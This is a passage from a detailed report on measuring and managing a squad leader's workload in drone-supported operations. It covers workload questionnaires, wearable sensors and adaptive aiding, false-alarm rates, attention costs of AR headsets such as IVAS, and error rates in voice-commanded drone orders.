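Researchers also dispute whether the score means much. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, challenge the way it is calculated. An average assumes that the step from 40 to 50 is as large as the step from 80 to 90, and people's ratings may not work that way. Matthews (2019) suggests that workload ratings may describe how people see themselves and be only loosely connected to how they process a task. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*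 (2025) gives the questionnaire 38% on a checklist for developing scales. The questionnaire is still an easy way to compare two versions of a headset with the same soldiers, provided that researchers report each dimension separately and also measure performance.

A planner can't use the questionnaire to detect that the leader is overloaded now, because people fill it in afterwards. Asking for ratings during the task can also miss periods of high workload. In the OFFSET exercise, an experimenter asked for ratings about every ten minutes. During one difficult shift, only one planned question fell in a period of high estimated workload, and a distraction prevented the experimenter from asking it.

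A low score can also be a problem. Too little work, or underload, can make people bored and complacent, and Cummings and Mitchell note that this can reduce situational awareness. This effect cannot be tested with the OFFSET data because no estimate fell to the underload threshold of 25. Underload is unlikely for a squad leader approaching a farm. It is a greater danger for someone who watches a reliable fleet from a console all night and may be slow to notice when a drone needs help.

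## Reading workload from wearable sensors and acting on it

Signals from the body, unlike questionnaire answers, are available during the task. For decades researchers have tried to use them for adaptive aiding, in which automation takes on work when the operator's measured state worsens and gives it back when it improves. At the farm, if the chest sensor indicated that the squad leader was overloaded, the planner might hold back minor messages until the overload passed. This depends on distinguishing mental strain from running, heat and fear, which also affect a soldier's body.

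### What each signal measures

Mental demand usually raises the heart rate and makes the gaps between beats more even. A common measure of this evenness is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. Suppose four successive gaps last 800, 820, 790 and 830 milliseconds. The changes between them are 20, −30 and 40 milliseconds. Squaring these, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives an RMSSD of about 31 milliseconds. A lower figure suggests more strain. Before calculating RMSSD, software has to find each heartbeat in the recording and discard false ones, which a slipping strap can produce.

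Alsanousi and Prabhu (2026) reviewed 37 sources in *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, and warn that exercise, temperature, breathing and emotion can each change heart signals even when the task gets no harder. Vine, Runswick and colleagues (2023) show how much marching can change heart rate in *Cognitive, Psychophysiological, and Perceptual Responses to a Repeated Military-Specific Load Carriage Treadmill*. They had 12 civilian men carry 25 kg on a treadmill while doing memory and shooting tasks. Heart rate averaged 105 beats a minute at a slow march and 133 at a fast one, and peaked at 157 during short runs. When the men did the march for the third time, after two rests, the averages were 118 and 146.

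An alarm calibrated on the first march would therefore go off too easily on the third. Software could correct for this by continually updating the leader's baseline, but Vogl (2026) points out in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* that the new baseline might then include the fatigue the system is supposed to detect.

Skin conductance reflects sweat gland activity. Software separates the signal into a slowly changing level and brief jumps, which follow a startling event or a sudden change in demand. The signal is easy to record, but fear, exertion, movement and air temperature all affect it, which makes it hard to interpret. Alsanousi and Prabhu conclude that skin conductance does not reliably distinguish levels of workload in a complex, changing task.

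Pupils widen with mental effort, though fear can widen them too. In pooled results from educational tasks, pupils were about 0.7 standard deviations wider when the work was hard. Software fills the gaps left by blinks and corrects for the direction of gaze and the brightness of the scene. The brightness correction would be difficult at dusk, when looking from a dark treeline to a bright headset marker shrinks a squad leader's pupils with no change in workload.

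Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software filters the recording, removes traces of blinks and muscle movement, and calculates the signal's strength in several frequency bands. At the front of the head, strength between about 4 and 8 cycles a second rises with demands on working memory. Alsanousi and Prabhu rate this as the best-supported EEG measure. Running and clenching the jaw add noise, some of it in the same bands, and removing it aggressively can also remove some of the brain signal.

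Near-infrared brain imaging shines light through the forehead to estimate changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Oxygen levels there generally rise with mental demand, but at very high workload they may fall, possibly because the person is tired or has disengaged. A planner could therefore mistake overload for a lighter workload. Head movement and dense hair interfere with the reading. Vogl notes that changes in blood flow outside the brain can also make it misleading. Running and heat both cause such changes.

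Speech needs no extra sensor, since the squad leader already talks to the drones. In *Predicting Cognitive Load and Operational Performance in a Simulated Marksmanship Task* (Rao, Smalt and colleagues, 2020), eight people shot at virtual targets while remembering three or six digits, then walked on a treadmill and said the digits aloud. Software analysed the timing and resonances of their voices. The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it would rank a random six-digit trial above a random three-digit one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Walking pattern scored about 0.95. The paper gives two scores for speech (0.78 and 0.86) and two for heart and breathing (0.56 and 0.64). The researchers treated heart and breathing as no better than chance.

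The speech software may have detected the length of the answer more than the strain of remembering it, because people with six digits to remember also had six digits to say, which made their recordings longer. The walking result comes from a treadmill at a set pace, and a ploughed field would change a soldier's steps for reasons unrelated to memory. Being out of breath or frightened would also change the voice.

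### Telling rest from work, and hard work from easy

Dias, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload*, put chest straps on 72 US Air Force clinicians during 26 simulated missions caring for critically ill patients in a parked aircraft. Nearly all the recordings were usable, and the clinicians found the straps comfortable. Median heart rate rose from 81 beats a minute while sitting at rest to 104 while working, and RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, fell from 34 to 21 milliseconds.

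The clinicians mostly stood while they worked, which could account for some of the change. To check, the researchers looked at 28 people during a simulated take-off, when they sat but kept planning their patients' care. Their heart rate was still about 20 beats per minute above rest, so posture alone doesn't explain the increase. But distinguishing rest from work is not difficult. The motion sensors did it too, and the clinicians' heart rate at work was about the same as that of Vine's men on their first slow march.

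The results were much weaker for workload, which a planner needs to know. None of the raw heart or motion measures tracked the clinicians' ratings on the NASA Task Load Index. After the researchers adjusted for each person's resting value, only RMSSD tracked reported mental demand, and it did so modestly (a standardised coefficient of −0.25). It also tracked time pressure and overall workload. The clinicians gave one set of ratings after each simulation, so the study can't show whether RMSSD follows workload from minute to minute, as adaptive aiding would require.

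Other military results are worse. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots whose reported mental effort rose during the mission. The paper reports that brain, heart and skin measures together explained only 2.2% of the variation in the pilots' reported workload, partly because the pilots differed so much from one another. *Perceived workload and heart rate variability in elite military pilots* cites earlier research suggesting that heart signals do not always change in proportion to reported workload, particularly in highly trained pilots.

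Self-reports are an imperfect standard, so a weak link with them doesn't prove that a sensor is useless. But there is little field evidence to counter these results. Alsanousi and Prabhu found that full evaluations in real operations were rare and that many studies used a few dozen people in a laboratory or simulator, often students or trainees. *Real-time monitoring of military health and readiness* (de Vries, van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) found few or no military examples of modelling cognitive outcomes such as mental fatigue, but it did find a model that used heart rate and acceleration to predict heat stroke 33 to 69 minutes before collapse, with high accuracy. A programme office can therefore make a much stronger case for the chest sensor as a medical device than as a detector of mental overload.

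Combining sensors can help if they have different weaknesses. For example, Alsanousi and Prabhu suggest pairing heart signals with pupil size where lighting is manageable. Adding skin conductance to a heart sensor would help less on a hill, because climbing affects both. A planner that treated those two signals as independent evidence would raise its confidence in the workload estimate without making the estimate more accurate.

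### From an estimate to an action

Suppose the software combines the squad leader's signals into a workload score out of 100. When the score passes 70, the planner holds back minor messages. The leader then has less to do, the score falls, and the messages resume. Engineers call this a closed loop, because holding back messages changes the score that triggered it.

DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme funded an early workload-sensing system for soldiers on foot. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, tested a message scheduler outdoors, using an EEG cap, a heart sensor and a computer in a backpack. When the software detected high workload, it sent low-priority radio messages to a handheld device as text. High-priority messages still came by radio, after a louder tone.

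Eight men with no military experience walked a route while playing a platoon leader. They counted reported civilians and soldiers, told squads when to move, and solved arithmetic problems that interrupted them twice a minute. In the hard sessions they received 8.7 messages a minute. With the scheduler, they kept significantly more accurate counts and sent the right squad forward more often. They answered the interruptions in an average of 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, but this difference was not statistically significant.

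But with the scheduler, the men answered none of the questions about the low-priority messages correctly, because they didn't read the texts. Without it, they answered 30% correctly. The researchers had these scores for only five of the eight men. *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier outdoor test in which message comprehension and situational awareness doubled, so how much people miss may depend on which messages the scheduler delays and when people get time to read them.

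The 2012 experiment also does not show how much the sensors contributed. Hearing fewer messages would probably have helped the men in the hard sessions even if a simple switch had delayed the messages. The easier sessions contained no low-priority messages, so the scheduler had none to delay wrongly.

Later work on drones made a better comparison by also testing aid given at random times. Vogl credits Wilson and Russell with classifying workload in real time from several body signals in 2003. By 2007, a neural network was using such signals to trigger aid for people operating simulated drones. They performed better with this aid than with no aid or with aid at random times. They performed best when researchers set the difficulty level that triggered aid for each operator, rather than using the group average. This is good evidence that timing matters, at least for people sitting at a console.

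Progress since then has been slower than those results might have suggested. Vogl, of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, cites a 2016 study in which EEG readings triggered aid in simulated air traffic control and a 2020 study of aid based on individual workload models. In a third experiment, from 2013, heart-rate triggers shifted work between person and machine more often than performance triggers did, and the benefits varied by task. Vogl concluded in November 2026 that such demonstrations show the loop can work but do not establish when a machine should act. *One size does not fit all*, which estimates workload from as little as 12 seconds of data, still describes switching on automation at a workload threshold as "theoretically possible".

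A designer may not need body sensors. In one experiment on supervising several uncrewed vehicles, an aid switched on when the operator's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. People noticed more changes and had a lower workload than when the aid was on all the time. The planner at the farm could similarly track how long the leader takes to answer proposals. If answers that usually take five seconds start taking thirty, something is wrong, even if the leader's heart rate hasn't changed. The leader might be ignoring the planner on purpose, but the delay is still a more direct measure than heart rate of the problem the designer wants to solve.

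### Most alarms can be false

*Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* lists simulator studies in which software classified pilots' mental states from EEG with accuracies of 75% to 86%. Suppose the squad's detector does about as well as the best of these, so that it flags 85% of the minutes in which the leader is overloaded (its sensitivity) and gives no alert in 85% of the others (its specificity). Suppose also that the leader is overloaded in 5% of minutes.

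Of every 1,000 minutes, 50 involve overload, and the detector catches 42.5 of them. It also raises false alarms in 142.5 of the other 950 minutes (15%), so only 23% of its 185 alarms are true. The leader would get about eleven alarms an hour, eight or nine of them false.

An experiment with equal numbers of hard and easy trials hides this problem, because overload is far more common there than on a patrol. The table shows how the result changes.

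| Situation | Minutes in overload | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the farm | 5% | 85% | 85% | 23% |
| Same, but catching more overload | 5% | 95% | 85% | 25% |
| Same, but with fewer false alarms | 5% | 85% | 99% | 82% |
| In a firefight | 50% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

When overload is rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than catching the last few cases. For the swarm commanders, whose estimated workload was in overload about 3% of the time, only about 15% of this detector's alarms would be true. The same detector would be quite good in a firefight, so the planner should take into account whether one is under way.

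Waiting for two alarms in a row would filter out some false alarms, but the aid would come a minute later. If errors in successive minutes were independent, 63% of the double alarms would be true, although the detector would catch only 72% of overload. The real gain would be smaller, because a climb that raises the leader's heart rate in one minute will probably still be raising it in the next.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does in response. Delaying a battery report for two minutes does almost no harm, while taking three drones away from the leader could leave a flank unwatched. Afergan (2014) limited the harm in a simulator for planning drone routes by triggering aid only when the software's confidence was high, and by changing only parts of the display that the user had no reason to monitor. Vogl describes a similar case in which a cockpit postpones a minor reminder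 during a difficult part of an approach but does not change the flight controls.

### Late aid and missing messages

Heart measures lag behind events because they are calculated over a period of time. Dias and colleagues used two-minute windows, so a minute into a firefight, half the data would still come from the walk before it. Ververs, one of the scheduler's developers, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that a heart measure of mental state takes about a minute. "It's not going to help you schedule information at this very moment," she said, but it might show whether someone could take on another task. The lag can also keep the aid running after it is needed, withholding messages from a leader who now has time to read them.

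A single threshold also makes the aid switch on and off repeatedly. If aid starts at a workload score of 70 and stops just below it, removing some work lowers the score, the aid stops, the work returns, and the score rises again. The leader's messages then arrive in bursts. Starting at 70 and stopping at 50 would reduce the switching. Dorneich and colleagues went further and kept their scheduler on until workload had fallen and the wearer had read the delayed messages and pressed a button. This avoided confusing gaps in the conversation, but radio messages don't resume if the wearer never reads the texts.

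Holding back the wrong message could do more harm than either. The designers of the scheduler experiment set each message's priority in advance, but in combat priority can change with the plan. A report that a neighbouring squad has moved behind the barn may be unimportant while everyone is walking, but it becomes vital once the planner proposes a strike there. The headset should therefore always deliver reports of friendly troops' positions and show how many other messages are waiting.

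The planner also needs a rule for when it loses the signal, because missing data from a loose strap doesn't mean the leader is calm. Vogl recommends deciding beforehand how the system will respond, such as by telling the user that monitoring has stopped.

### Who else can use the data

Removing a soldier's name from a heart recording doesn't make it anonymous, because the heartbeat can identify the soldier. *Tactical-Grade Wearables and Authentication Biometrics* (Agiomavritis and Karanasiou, 2026) reports laboratory tests in which software recognised people from the electrical pattern of their heartbeat with error rates below 2%.

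Agiomavritis and Karanasiou also list data tapping, spoofing (imitating a genuine signal) and replay (resending an old recording) among the threats to wearable systems. An enemy who tapped the squad's data might learn that its leader was exhausted. Replaying a recording of an overloaded leader could make the planner hold back messages, and replaying one of a calm leader could make it send more work when the leader was struggling. Encryption and checks that each reading is new would help. So would processing signals on the soldier's own equipment and transmitting as little as possible, since an enemy may also be able to locate a radio by its transmissions.

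The soldier's own side can misuse the data too. The 4th Infantry Division's medical trial fed the readings into command software, so commanders may already be able to see them. De Vries and colleagues envisage a system that would also use sources such as medical records to score a soldier's physical, emotional, cognitive and social capacities. Such scores could help a commander decide who needs rest, but they could also count against a soldier seeking promotion or be cited after a mistaken strike as proof that the squad leader was calm and therefore careless.

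Sensor data would be poor evidence in a disciplinary case because the signals track mental demand so weakly. Using it that way would also make the data worse, since soldiers who expect their heart rate to appear in a disciplinary file have good reason to wear the strap badly or leave it off. Before issuing the sensors, an army should settle in writing who can see the data, for what purpose and for how long. If the planner uses the workload score only to time messages, it can delete the score within minutes. Medics may need to keep heart rate and temperature for longer, but they don't need the workload score.

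## Showing information in a headset without hiding the scene

Even a well-timed message can do harm if it covers something the squad leader needs to see. The leader's augmented reality glasses draw maps and markers over the real view, so any symbol can hide the barn, the ditch or the treeline, or distract from them.

A leader who checks a map on a handheld device has to look down, find the place, look up and find it again in the landscape. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) cites research in which the eyes took up to four seconds to refocus between near and far objects. A head-up display avoids this refocusing by making its symbols appear as far away as the scene. It can also show where the rest of the squad is, which a leader otherwise has to remember or ask for by radio, and mark a threat that only a drone has detected.

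More information doesn't always make a soldier more aware of the situation. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) applied Endsley's model of situational awareness to helmet displays. In that model, attention and working memory are the main limits on awareness, and a headset doesn't increase either.

Symbols can also appear in the wrong place. To put a marker on the tractor, the headset has to measure where the leader is standing and which way the leader's head is pointing. If the measured direction is off by two degrees, a marker 200 metres away appears about seven metres to one side, perhaps on the farmhouse door.

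Even an accurate marker can cause attentional tunnelling, which means fixing on what a display highlights and missing what it does not.

### What people miss beside a marked target

Yeh and colleagues tested for this with 16 people, eight of them military, in a room with hilly terrain projected on three walls. Participants searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines through glasses that simulated a helmet display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half the mines, and became a box once the target came into view. A nuclear device occasionally appeared close to a tank or a soldier. It never had an arrow, but it stood out more than the other targets, and participants knew that reporting it took priority.

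The arrow helped people find mines much faster, but they detected the nuclear device only 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier.

The experiment's design may exaggerate that gap. Each trial ended once the participant had reported one object, so an arrow that led quickly to the tank left less time to notice the device. Tanks and soldiers also look different, with or without markers. Still, something similar could happen at the farm, where a leader may deal with the marked barn and move on before looking at the ditch.

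More reliable cues may make tunnelling worse. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* compared cues that were always right with cues that were right 75% of the time. People noticed unexpected targets beside a cued object more often with the less reliable cues.

Dense graphics can have a similar effect without any arrows. Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *On the Go with AR*, had people walk through an indoor space looking for 12 glowing half-spheres, some real and some virtual. When graphics covered about two-thirds of the walls, participants turned their heads more and were less aware of a conspicuous model of Godzilla. However, they found real targets more easily than virtual ones, so virtual objects don't always draw attention away from real ones.

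Drivers and pilots have had similar trouble. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites research in which drivers with an augmented-reality display were less likely to see pedestrians. Pilots with head-mounted displays kept closer to their flight path but were more likely to miss critical, unexpected events.

### When a handheld map is better

*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) reports two experiments comparing a helmet display with a handheld one. When the display had few symbols, people were better at finding marked targets with the helmet display, even if the markers were imprecise, but it gave no advantage for unmarked targets. When the helmet display also showed irrelevant information, people detected targets less well than with the handheld one, and this disadvantage grew with the amount of data they had to inspect.

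*Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) reports a related trade-off with a modern headset, Microsoft's HoloLens 2. The analysis covered 49 students who saw a map either laid over a picture of a landscape or beside it. The overlay increased the average answer time from 7.45 to 7.90 seconds. It also led to more mistakes in finding camouflaged soldiers and vehicles in the landscape, but fewer in reading the map.

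The students sat and looked at flat images, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the field. Still, the overlay made the map easier to read but the landscape harder to read, which is a problem for a squad under threat. It would be safer to keep the full map and drone video on the handheld device, for use behind cover, and show only a few symbols in the glasses.

### When the marker is wrong

The arrows in the 1998 experiment always pointed at real targets, but a planner's markers sometimes won't. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 students wearing a HoloLens 2 searched for one object among 48 made of toy blocks. They worked either without help or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small overhead map highlighting it, or a picture of it.

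The cues were always right for half the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the rest, who had been warned that the cues might be wrong. A wrong cue pointed to a lookalike, a mistake image-recognition software might make. The correct response on those trials was to report that the object was missing.

Students were right about 65% of the time without help and 89% of the time with a correct arrow. With a wrong arrow, they were right 13% of the time, and a wrong overhead map gave similar results. Accuracy with the picture fell less, from 80% when it was correct to 43% when it was wrong, probably because students compared it carefully with the object in front of them. This took time, and they were slower with the picture than with no help.

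The wrong cue may not explain the whole fall in accuracy, because it is hard to be sure that something is missing when a near copy is in the room. Each student also saw only two wrong cues of each type. Even so, an average can mislead a designer. With one cue in six wrong, overall accuracy is similar, at about 76% with the arrow and 74% with the picture, but about 61% of the errors with the arrow happen when the cue is wrong, compared with 36% with the picture.

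Warden and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers received cues that were right 85% of the time. An arrow in a headset helped them more than a handheld display when the cue was right, and misled them more when it was wrong.

### IVAS in the test reports

The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a military version of HoloLens. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a headset with night vision, thermal imaging and a compass. The headset could also show the view through a rifle's sight and let soldiers share data within their company. In March 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a ten-year contract worth up to $21.9 billion, according to NTSA's *Army hopeful troubled headset program is finally looking up*.

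DOT&E reported that conventional soldiers and marines who tried a prototype headset in late 2019 thought it could be useful. In its 2021 report, opinions of a later version ranged from neutral to slightly negative. Janes quotes the office's finding that soldiers lacked confidence in their ability to perform the most essential combat tasks "effectively and safely" in the headset.

In the next field test, in May and June 2022, soldiers had headaches, eyestrain and nausea. DOT&E found that a majority of the soldiers had at least one symptom, and Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that over 80% of those with discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours. According to the test office, as quoted by NTSA, soldiers did better on their missions with their existing equipment. With IVAS, they hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them.

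These results don't show that augmented reality itself makes soldiers worse at fighting. The soldiers also complained that the headset was bulky and unreliable, worked poorly in low light, limited their peripheral vision and made it hard to tell friend from foe. Any of these problems could slow a shot. But soldiers have to use the whole device, and a well-designed map would not make up for a headset that makes them sick.

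The Army fixed some faults and left others for a redesigned version, IVAS 1.2. Shephard Media's *IVAS 1.2 receives ‘very positive’ feedback in initial trials, says US Army* reported that an Army official called soldiers' feedback after early trials of that version "very positive". But DOT&E noted that the 2024 trials were not meant to represent operational conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* cites a finding by Congress's auditors that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed earlier problems, including poor low-light performance and weight on the helmet.

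The Army cancelled an operational assessment of the redesigned IVAS headset planned for April 2025 and approved the transfer of the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company. It also ended plans to test, produce or field any version of IVAS. The redesigned headset therefore never had the test that could have confirmed or contradicted the favourable early feedback.

### Soldier Borne Mission Command

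The replacement programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, began in 2025 with a move from goggles towards glasses. That September, Rivet announced a $195 million agreement and Anduril a $159 million contract (Simkins, 2025, *Here’s what’s new in soldier gear in 2025 and beyond*). DefenseScoop also lists Elbit Systems of America as a prototype provider, although Terrill counts only Rivet and Anduril as the selected contractors. Rivet first designed its glasses to give infantry targeting and navigation information, and has since expanded them to other uses, including mechanical work.

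Soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment tested Anduril's first prototypes outdoors near Seattle around early August 2026. When DefenseScoop reported on the test later that month, Anduril was still waiting for Army permission to release the Rangers' comments. The company had already decided that the night-vision sensor bar, which folds down over the glasses, was not right for night use. It plans to deliver 170 redesigned prototypes with digital night vision, and testing should start in early 2027.

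Some of Anduril's changes respond to complaints about IVAS. The company says its display weighs about 110 grams and that some functions that used to take 21 button presses now take two. Fewer presses probably make the headset easier to operate, but trials have not yet measured whether a soldier's total workload falls in a firefight.

The same caution applies to EagleEye, a separate Anduril headset intended first for special operations forces. An Anduril representative said that it has a 90-degree field of view and provides "full situational awareness without being distracted" (Nieberg, 2026, *The battery for this next-gen headset is built into the ballistic plate*). Anyone with the headset can check the field of view, but checking the claim about awareness requires an experiment with soldiers, including a test of whether they notice threats that the headset hasn't marked.

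### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) provides that test by comparing what people know with what was happening. A questionnaire about how aware soldiers felt can't do this, because a leader who missed the riflemen in the ditch doesn't know they were there. To use SAGAT, researchers work out what information a person needs for the task and write questions about it. They stop a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the displays and ask some of the questions before restarting. Since the simulation records where everything was, they can mark each answer right or wrong. The pauses in the FleetScape drone experiment worked in much the same way.

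Three questions for the squad leader could cover Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In this version of the farm, a man is standing by the tractor and the two riflemen are in the ditch, and none of them has a marker.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | On this blank map, where is everyone outside your squad? | The man and both riflemen, each to within 25 metres |
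| Understanding | Who could fire on the squad from where they are now? | The two riflemen, who are armed and have a clear line of sight |
| Anticipating | If the squad stays on its route, where will it next lose cover? | A gap in the hedge 80 metres ahead |

None of the questions mentions the ditch, because that would give the answer away. The researchers should ask the same questions when leaders use the headset and when they use a radio and handheld map, with a different scenario of similar difficulty for each.

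Headset tests should score marked and unmarked objects separately. Suppose there are two marked objects for every unmarked one, and the headset raises correct answers about marked objects from 60% to 90% but lowers those about unmarked objects from 70% to 50%. The average still rises from 63% to 77%, so a programme office that saw only the average might approve a headset that makes unmarked threats, such as hidden riflemen, harder to notice.

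The method tests memory, so it can penalise a leader who hasn't memorised a position because the headset always shows it. Stopping the action may also change how people behave afterwards, and it is much harder to do in a live exercise. Researchers should therefore also record whether the leader reports the riflemen without prompting, and how long that takes.

### What to show and how to clear it

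A cautious default would show only friendly positions, the number of waiting messages, urgent warnings and the direction of the next point on the route. The leader could call up anything else. Threat markers are harder to decide on, because they help with marked threats but can hide unmarked ones. One compromise is to show only threats that could affect the squad in the next few minutes and leave the rest on the handheld map.

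A marker should also leave the object visible. In the 1998 experiment, people identified friends and enemies more accurately when the box stayed in a fixed place on the display than when it sat over the target. But people using symbols tied to the landscape were better at noticing the nuclear device beside an unmarked soldier. A small bracket that follows the tractor but sits just above it might provide both benefits, though this would need to be tested.

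The shape of the marker can show uncertainty. If the position is uncertain, the headset can draw a ring wide enough to cover the likely error. If the identity is uncertain, it can draw a dashed outline labelled "vehicle?" and reserve the solid enemy symbol for objects a person has checked. The label can include the age of the sighting, since a vehicle seen six minutes ago may have moved. A confidence score could appear with the still image that opens on request, although the score can change how much the leader trusts the marker.

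The glasses mark only what the drones have found, so an empty ditch and an unsearched ditch look identical to the leader. The handheld map should therefore shade ground that no drone has searched recently. Searched ground may still hide somebody, so the map should never label it "clear" just because the software found nothing.

When shooting starts, the leader needs to clear everything from the display at once. Anduril describes a control in its Soldier Borne Mission Command headset that returns the wearer to an ordinary view, and a "kill switch" in EagleEye. Such a control should be a physical button that a gloved hand can find without letting go of the rifle, because a spoken command may fail in gunfire. The view should stay clear until the leader turns the display back on. Until then, audio alerts can warn of incoming fire and nearby friendly troops.

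Clearing the view is more complicated with digital night vision because the wearer sees the scene on a screen. Removing the symbols still leaves a camera image, and a dead battery may leave no image at all. The leader must be able to push the display out of the way with one hand, and testers should time soldiers doing this in the dark.

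## Giving orders to machines by voice

A soldier wearing gloves can press a button for a simple command, such as clearing the display, but an order to send two particular drones behind a particular barn is too specific for a button. A leader can speak that order while keeping both hands on the rifle and both eyes on the treeline. Most people also talk faster than they type, especially under stress, as Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) points out.

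A squad leader might say, "Drones three and four, look behind that barn, from the north, above forty metres, now." The order has six elements: which drones, what they should do, where, from which side, how high and when. Any of these can be lost or altered before the order reaches the drones.

### From the voice to the drones

A microphone first records the order. The National Research Council warned in 1997 that battlefield noise, at its loudest, stops any sensible message from getting in or out. *Soldier experiments and assessments using SPEAR speech control system for UGVs* (Brown, Blanco and colleagues, 2010) describes one remedy, an earpiece that picks up the voice inside the ear canal and cuts outside noise by up to 30 decibels, or a thousandfold in sound power. But a rifle fired beside the leader can be more than 30 decibels louder than a shout, so a shot may still drown out a word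 such as "north" or "four".

Recognition software turns the spoken order into text. Frightened or breathless people speak louder, higher and in shorter bursts, so software trained mostly on calm speech will make more mistakes with them. It will also make more mistakes with accents that are rare in its training recordings, so a system with good average accuracy can still work badly for a particular sergeant. Some words, such as "forty" and "fourteen", are easy to confuse. Saying "four zero" for forty, as soldiers do on the radio, helps.

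Next, a language model or a simpler program works out the intent and fills in a form with a space for each element. The farm has two barns, so "that barn" doesn't identify the place. If the leader forgets to give a height, a language model may supply a plausible one. Manson notes in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that such models can produce content with no basis in reality and present it as reliable. On the form, an invented height of 40 metres looks the same as one the leader ordered.

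Even careful orders leave gaps. A sample order in the Pentagon's guidance to companies, quoted by Breaking Defense, tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses. A soldier would know this from the briefing, but software must be given the information in advance or prompt the operator for it.

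The planner then splits the intent into tasks, such as sending drone three to the east side of the barn and drone four to the west. It can make mistakes even when every word was recognized correctly, for example by assigning drone four a seven-minute job when its battery will last only six.

The machine reads the order back so that the leader can accept or correct it. The read-back should present the tasks that the drones are about to carry out. If the order is to look behind a barn, the headset should outline the barn that the software has picked. Repeating the leader's own words would be a common design mistake, because "Looking behind that barn" sounds correct even if the software has picked the wrong one.

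Finally, the drones act if the order reaches them. Drone three may receive it while drone four is out of contact behind a hill. The Pentagon's guidance, quoted by Breaking Defense, allows for broken links and requires a realistic picture of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". The leader's map should therefore show that drone four has not received the order. A late order can be worse than a lost one, because the squad may have moved behind the barn if the order takes two minutes to arrive. Each order should therefore carry a time after which the drones ignore it.

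### Six elements at 98%

If the system gets each of an order's six elements right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole order right 0.98⁶ = 88.6% of the time. About 11% of orders contain an error. A read-back that catches nine errors in ten cuts this to about 1%. A leader who gives 30 orders an hour would then have about one wrong order every three hours, instead of three or four every hour.

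Both figures in that calculation are assumptions, and both get worse in combat. The table shows the results when noise lowers the accuracy for each element, or when a distracted leader catches only half the errors.

| Each element right | Orders with an error | After a read-back that catches 9 in 10 | After a read-back that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 11.4% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
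| 90% | 46.9% | 4.7% | 23.4% |

Real errors also come in clusters, because a burst of gunfire drowns out several words together. For the same accuracy per element, clustering produces fewer wrong orders, but each contains more errors. This probably makes the read-back more effective, since a leader will notice a garbled order more easily than one whose only mistake is naming the wrong barn.

### What a read-back costs

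Kancler, Arbuckle and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborator Support*, timed read-backs at a US Air Force laboratory. Ten people watched three simulated drones and reported events to a second person, with seven items in each report. In half the trials, the second person answered each item with "OK" or "recheck". A spoken report took 21.0 seconds without these read-backs and 32.1 seconds with them, an increase of about 1.6 seconds per item. A chat report took 30.7 seconds without them and 57.2 seconds with them.

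At the spoken rate, reading back six elements would take about nine and a half seconds. Adding this to the 15 seconds the leader needs to deal with a drone would cut the simple fan-out estimate from nine drones to just under six.

The read-back made no significant difference to critical errors, such as wrong or missing information, so the experiment doesn't support the trade-off between speed and accuracy mentioned in its summary. It isn't strong evidence against read-backs either. The room held no more than three people, participants had a script to follow, and a modest benefit could easily go undetected with only ten people. The second person also did the checking, whereas a squad leader has to check the machine. Ratings of overall workload did not rise significantly, but the participants were not under fire.

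### Busy hands and a busy radio

A spoken read-back occupies the leader's ears, and one shown in the headset occupies the eyes. Wickens's multiple-resource theory helps to predict which matters more. According to the theory, attention consists of several separate resources, and two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same ones. Tasks can differ in whether information is seen or heard, whether the person handles it as words or as positions in space, and whether the work is perceiving and thinking or responding, by hand or by voice.

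Steering a drone by hand while watching the treeline is hard because both tasks require the eyes and spatial thinking, and the leader has to take a hand off the rifle. Spoken orders avoid most of that overlap. But if the company commander is talking on the radio, the leader has to handle two streams of speech and can reply to only one at a time. Spoken orders also don't reduce the thinking required, since deciding where to send a drone still competes with deciding where to send the machine gunner.

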